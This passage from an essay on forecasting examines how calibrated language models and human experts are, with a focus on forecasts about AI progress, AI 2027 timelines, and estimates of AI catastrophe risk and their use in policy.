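Other studies from 2025 found overconfidence instead. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted.

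Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel instructed the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant. When they were more than 90% confident, they were still wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share correct. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 of the untrained volunteers working alone. GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points and Qwen3-235B by 16. The comparison with the volunteers is only rough because the tournament used different questions.

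Nel's claim that four of the five models did worse than a constant base-rate forecast is doubtful. The instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. The correct answer was "yes" on 40% of the questions, so if GPT-5.2 had answered "yes" whenever its figure was above 50%, it would have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no". The scoring would then have counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The error rates for forecasts with over 90% confidence don't have this problem, because they treat 5% and 95% as equally confident.

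Several differences between the studies may explain why some models hedged and others overclaimed:

- **Information.** Nel's models saw only the question and its rules, while Bridgewater's could search the news. When Alur and colleagues turned off search for 64 live market questions, their system's score worsened from 0.1002 to 0.3609. That is worse than always saying 50%, so without search the system was often confidently wrong. Extremizing may have made this worse, since it pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.
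- **Pooling.** Bridgewater's results are for averages of ten runs, which are less extreme than single answers.
- **The model.** Bridgewater mainly used o3, which was among the better-calibrated models in Lu's study.
- **The wording of the request.** Lu also asked the models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. Two versions of Claude Sonnet then became severely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

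Information can't be the whole explanation, because Lu's models had news and were still overconfident. Measuring how much each of these features matters would take an experiment that varied them one at a time. Until then, it is too general to say either that language models are overconfident or that they hedge. Anyone using a model's forecasts needs a record of that model's results with the same prompt and sources before deciding whether to make its forecasts more or less confident.

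### Giving a model the commandment

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock and Mellers, tested whether the advice itself could correct a model's forecasts. They gave models from 2024 a set of 100 ForecastBench questions with many different prompts, and compared each prompt with a plain request for a probability.

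In the first experiment, one prompt told four models to be cautious of overconfidence and to consider the uncertainties carefully. It had no effect on the Brier score. It didn't make the forecasts more cautious either, since they were 13.7 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 under the plain request. The forecasts were already near 50% without the warning, so warning against overconfidence may have been the wrong advice.

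The second experiment used six models, including two that reason at length before answering. One long prompt contained instructions to act as superforecasters, an explanation of calibration and resolution, and Tetlock and Gardner's commandments, including the one about balancing underconfidence and overconfidence. It lowered the Brier score by 0.002, a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. With another prompt, the models made a forecast, checked whether it was overconfident or underconfident, and then revised it. This raised the score by 0.004, which is worse, but that change was not significant either.

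The margin of error on these figures is roughly 0.01 either way, and the models' scores averaged a little over 0.21. A 10% improvement from the commandments prompt, like the one Tetlock and Gardner report for their human tutorial, is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a 5% improvement. The prompt, like the human training, combined the seventh commandment with other advice, so the result doesn't isolate its effect. The models also had no access to news and no record of their past forecasts, so they couldn't tell whether they were underconfident or overconfident.

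## Confident and vague forecasts about AI

A 2026 headline, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, sounds alarming but can't be proved wrong. If a disaster happens by 2030, the headline will look prescient, and if none does, it will still be true that the risks could have turned catastrophic. "Catastrophic" also has no threshold, so people could argue afterwards about whether a bad year for cyberattacks counted. The survey behind the story asked experts for probabilities and set thresholds, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the headline introduced much of the vagueness.

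Optimists also make forecasts that nobody can score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help.

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date and a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies with Tetlock, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey behind its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough replacement for the headline: "There is a 16% chance that by the end of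 2031 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage."

A reader might have taken the headline to mean a much worse event, such as AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The same experts gave that about a 0.3% chance. The headline fits both forecasts, though the experts rated one event about fifty times as likely as the other. Even the rewritten version should name someone to decide whether an event was "AI-driven".

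### A confident "no"

In 2022, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, along with shorter-range questions that would show how accurate they were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four were about AI milestones, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

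| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% is as confident as one of 97.7%, because it implies a 97.7% chance that the event won't happen. It can still look cautious, because it gives a bold claim little chance of being true. When AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% received a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% received 0.84, which is also very bad.

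The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

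### How much four surprises prove

One surprise is weak evidence of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. The Olympiad result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1, which should shift a reader's trust only a little.

Four surprises in the same direction are less damning than they look, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who got that wrong was likely to miss on all of them. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent therefore exaggerates the experts' advantage. It gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which favours the experts by roughly 65 to 1.

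At the other extreme, suppose that each milestone was bound to happen whenever a less likely one did. Then the chance of getting all four would be the chance of the least likely, the Olympiad gold, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four results together would favor the experts by 3.7 to 1, the same as the Olympiad result alone. The true weight of the evidence is somewhere between that and 65 to 1. Adding a dozen more benchmarks would lengthen the list of failures without adding much evidence, unless some of them measured something other than the general pace of progress.

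Bold forecasts that AI would succeed have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold came true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

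### What the expert panel expects now

Lab leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the institute's panel expected slower progress. In 2025, its experts considered three scenarios for 2030. On average, they gave a 23% probability to the "rapid" scenario, which is the closest to what the lab leaders describe, and 28% to one in which AI barely improves.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's newest timelines, from a survey in April and May 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that it would come by 2050. Together, these forecasts imply only a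 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though newspapers would probably report that experts expect it by then.

Earlier surveys of AI researchers gave a median forecast for AGI of 2061 and, in 2023, 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does not settle whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The panel's forecast of 2050 would also fit that habit.

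On nearer-term questions, AI progress has been faster than the panel forecast. The research organisation METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

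The panel also gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports solutions to two of the seven. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

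Yet one very low forecast on this question will probably turn out to be right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. He had read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and won't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication. A solution published in autumn 2026 therefore can't count before autumn 2028, however good AI is at mathematics. A forecaster who said 2% because the problems seemed too hard for a machine would get the same score for a much worse reason.

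### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, looked like a confident forecast of very fast progress. It describes AI systems taking over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

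AI 2027 was a less confident forecast than its title suggests. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a January 2026 clarification, its authors were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. That year was roughly their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Someone who gives 20% to 2027 and less to every other year considers 2027 the most likely year, but still sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive then. A title with one year in it can't convey that uncertainty, and many readers took the scenario as a prediction. This was a fault in how the authors presented the forecast, which is separate from whether they were overconfident.

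Critics also attacked the model behind the dates. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal objected to its treatment of the task lengths that METR measures. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10T,$$

so with a first doubling of five months, AI could do tasks of any length within 50 months, however short the tasks it could do at the start. The choice of curve was doing much of the work, and titotal thought the authors had given little evidence for it. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea of accelerating growth. An AI that can do everything people do has no maximum task length, so if one ever arrives, the curve has to shoot up at some point. That's a fair argument for some acceleration, though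 it doesn't show when it starts or how steep it is.

*AI 2027* did make predictions specific enough to grade. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The AI Futures Project also admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error. Progress in task length matched the trajectory it had meant to show, but ran at only 66% of the pace of the one on the graph.

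Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) got the 65% by averaging over categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%. In an update to the same post, they said that data up to July 2026 suggested about 75% by their own method.

Their timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from 2029 in early 2026 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows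 development much.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. So the alarmed forecasters had also been confident that something would not happen, and METR's estimate was evidence against them.

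It's less clear that the new dates deserve much confidence. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, and the low end would have been much closer to the model's prediction. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several other methods, most of which pointed to 2027 or 2028. But some of these extrapolate from staff members' reports of how much AI helps them or from Anthropic's data on automation, and another starts from METR's estimate. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together, as the superforecasters were on the four milestones.

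### The chance of catastrophe

Forecasters can learn within a year or two that they were wrong about a benchmark, but they may never get that feedback about human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The participants had four months to persuade each other and incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views.

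The newer estimates also disagree, and they don't all concern the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The estimates from language models were 6% and 12.3%. The institute contrasts these with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But at an Axios event in 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is a precise number for a vague event, so readers can fill in whichever disaster they have in mind.

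Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability could provide one if it came from past frequencies, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does, but no past events are similar enough to AI extinction. It could also come from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. The remaining basis is the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't check whether anyone is good at judging such rare events. They conclude that the estimates are guesses, even though they look like measurements.

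Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to check. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 higher than one who says 1%. To favour a forecaster who always says 0.38% over one who always says 3% by 20 to 1, we would need about 113 independent questions on which nothing happened. A good record on easier questions doesn't settle who is right either. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's well-regarded 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't, and that the chance of catastrophe depends on politics too.

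The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Suppose delaying a new AI system would cost 1% of the loss it would prevent if a catastrophe were coming. A government is then acting as if the chance of catastrophe were above 1% if it imposes the delay, and below 1% if it doesn't. Others will find that assumption harder to challenge if the government doesn't state it.

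This reply is right, but it doesn't justify the published estimates. The hidden number is only a limit, "below 1%" or "above 1%", and a government can often tell whether the probability is above or below 1% without choosing between 2% and 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but someone still has to say how wide that range is. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel with Tetlock, so he evidently thinks forecasts about AI are worth collecting.

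### Does modesty favour a low number?

In "The Sin of Underconfidence" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued that people who study human biases can overcorrect and come to distrust conclusions they have good reason to hold. They may also stick to easy questions where they can't be embarrassed, and never find out how much they could have got right. He recommended trying harder predictions and seeing what happens.

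Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that if other people are as well informed as you and reason as well, you have no more reason to trust your own view than theirs, so your final estimate should give theirs equal weight. If the two groups in the tournament had done this, both would have ended up between 0.38% and 3%. The simple average of those two figures is about 1.7%.

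Yudkowsky's remedy works best where forecasters can test themselves, which they can't do with extinction. Lewis's rule requires agreement about who is equally reliable, and this was part of the two groups' disagreement. The superforecasters could point to their record on geopolitics and the experts to their knowledge of AI. Modesty can lead to either a low or a high forecast. People who distrust dramatic arguments will want to stay near zero, although a forecast of 0.38% expresses great confidence that extinction won't happen. Those who doubt their own ability to rule things out will want to go higher, and may end up at a figure that most people would call alarmist.

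### Agreeing on the odds and disagreeing on the policy

Forecasters who agree on a probability can still disagree about what to do, because the threshold for acting depends on how a precaution's cost compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose two officials both accept the panel's 2% for 2050 and are considering a licensing rule for powerful AI. One thinks the rule would cost a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, so her threshold is 1% and she supports it. The other thinks it would cost a twentieth, so his threshold is 5% and he opposes it.

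People who disagree about the odds can still agree on a policy. If a reporting rule would reliably prevent a catastrophe and cost a thousandth of the loss from it, the rule is worth adopting when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that, so both groups should support the rule. But if the rule would prevent the catastrophe only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1%, and only the experts should support it. So the effectiveness of a policy can matter as much as the size of the risk, and it's often easier to study.

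Some institutions use a fixed threshold instead. IDM notes that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally require action. This rule is simple to apply, but if institutions acted only at that threshold, they would not take even cheap precautions against a 3% risk.

### The same tests for both sides

Forecasters can make a forecast about 2100 easier to check by asking what would change it sooner. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 people. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

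Anyone who answers such a question has to allow for both outcomes. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% thinks AI agents are as likely as not to be able to run a company by 2030, and would go up to 30% if they could. The forecaster must then go down to 10% if they can't, because the two estimates have to average to the current one. A forecaster who would become more worried if progress were fast, but no less worried if it were slow, is already reporting too low a number. Likewise, a sceptic who takes every failure of AI as confirmation but explains away every success is reporting too high a number.

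The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be an early test for the alarmed side. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace a company's researchers, and nobody has slowed development much, that should count against its authors. A long pause would make the forecast impossible to score, and the authors are calling for one, so they should say in advance how much of a slowdown would void the forecast.

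One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.
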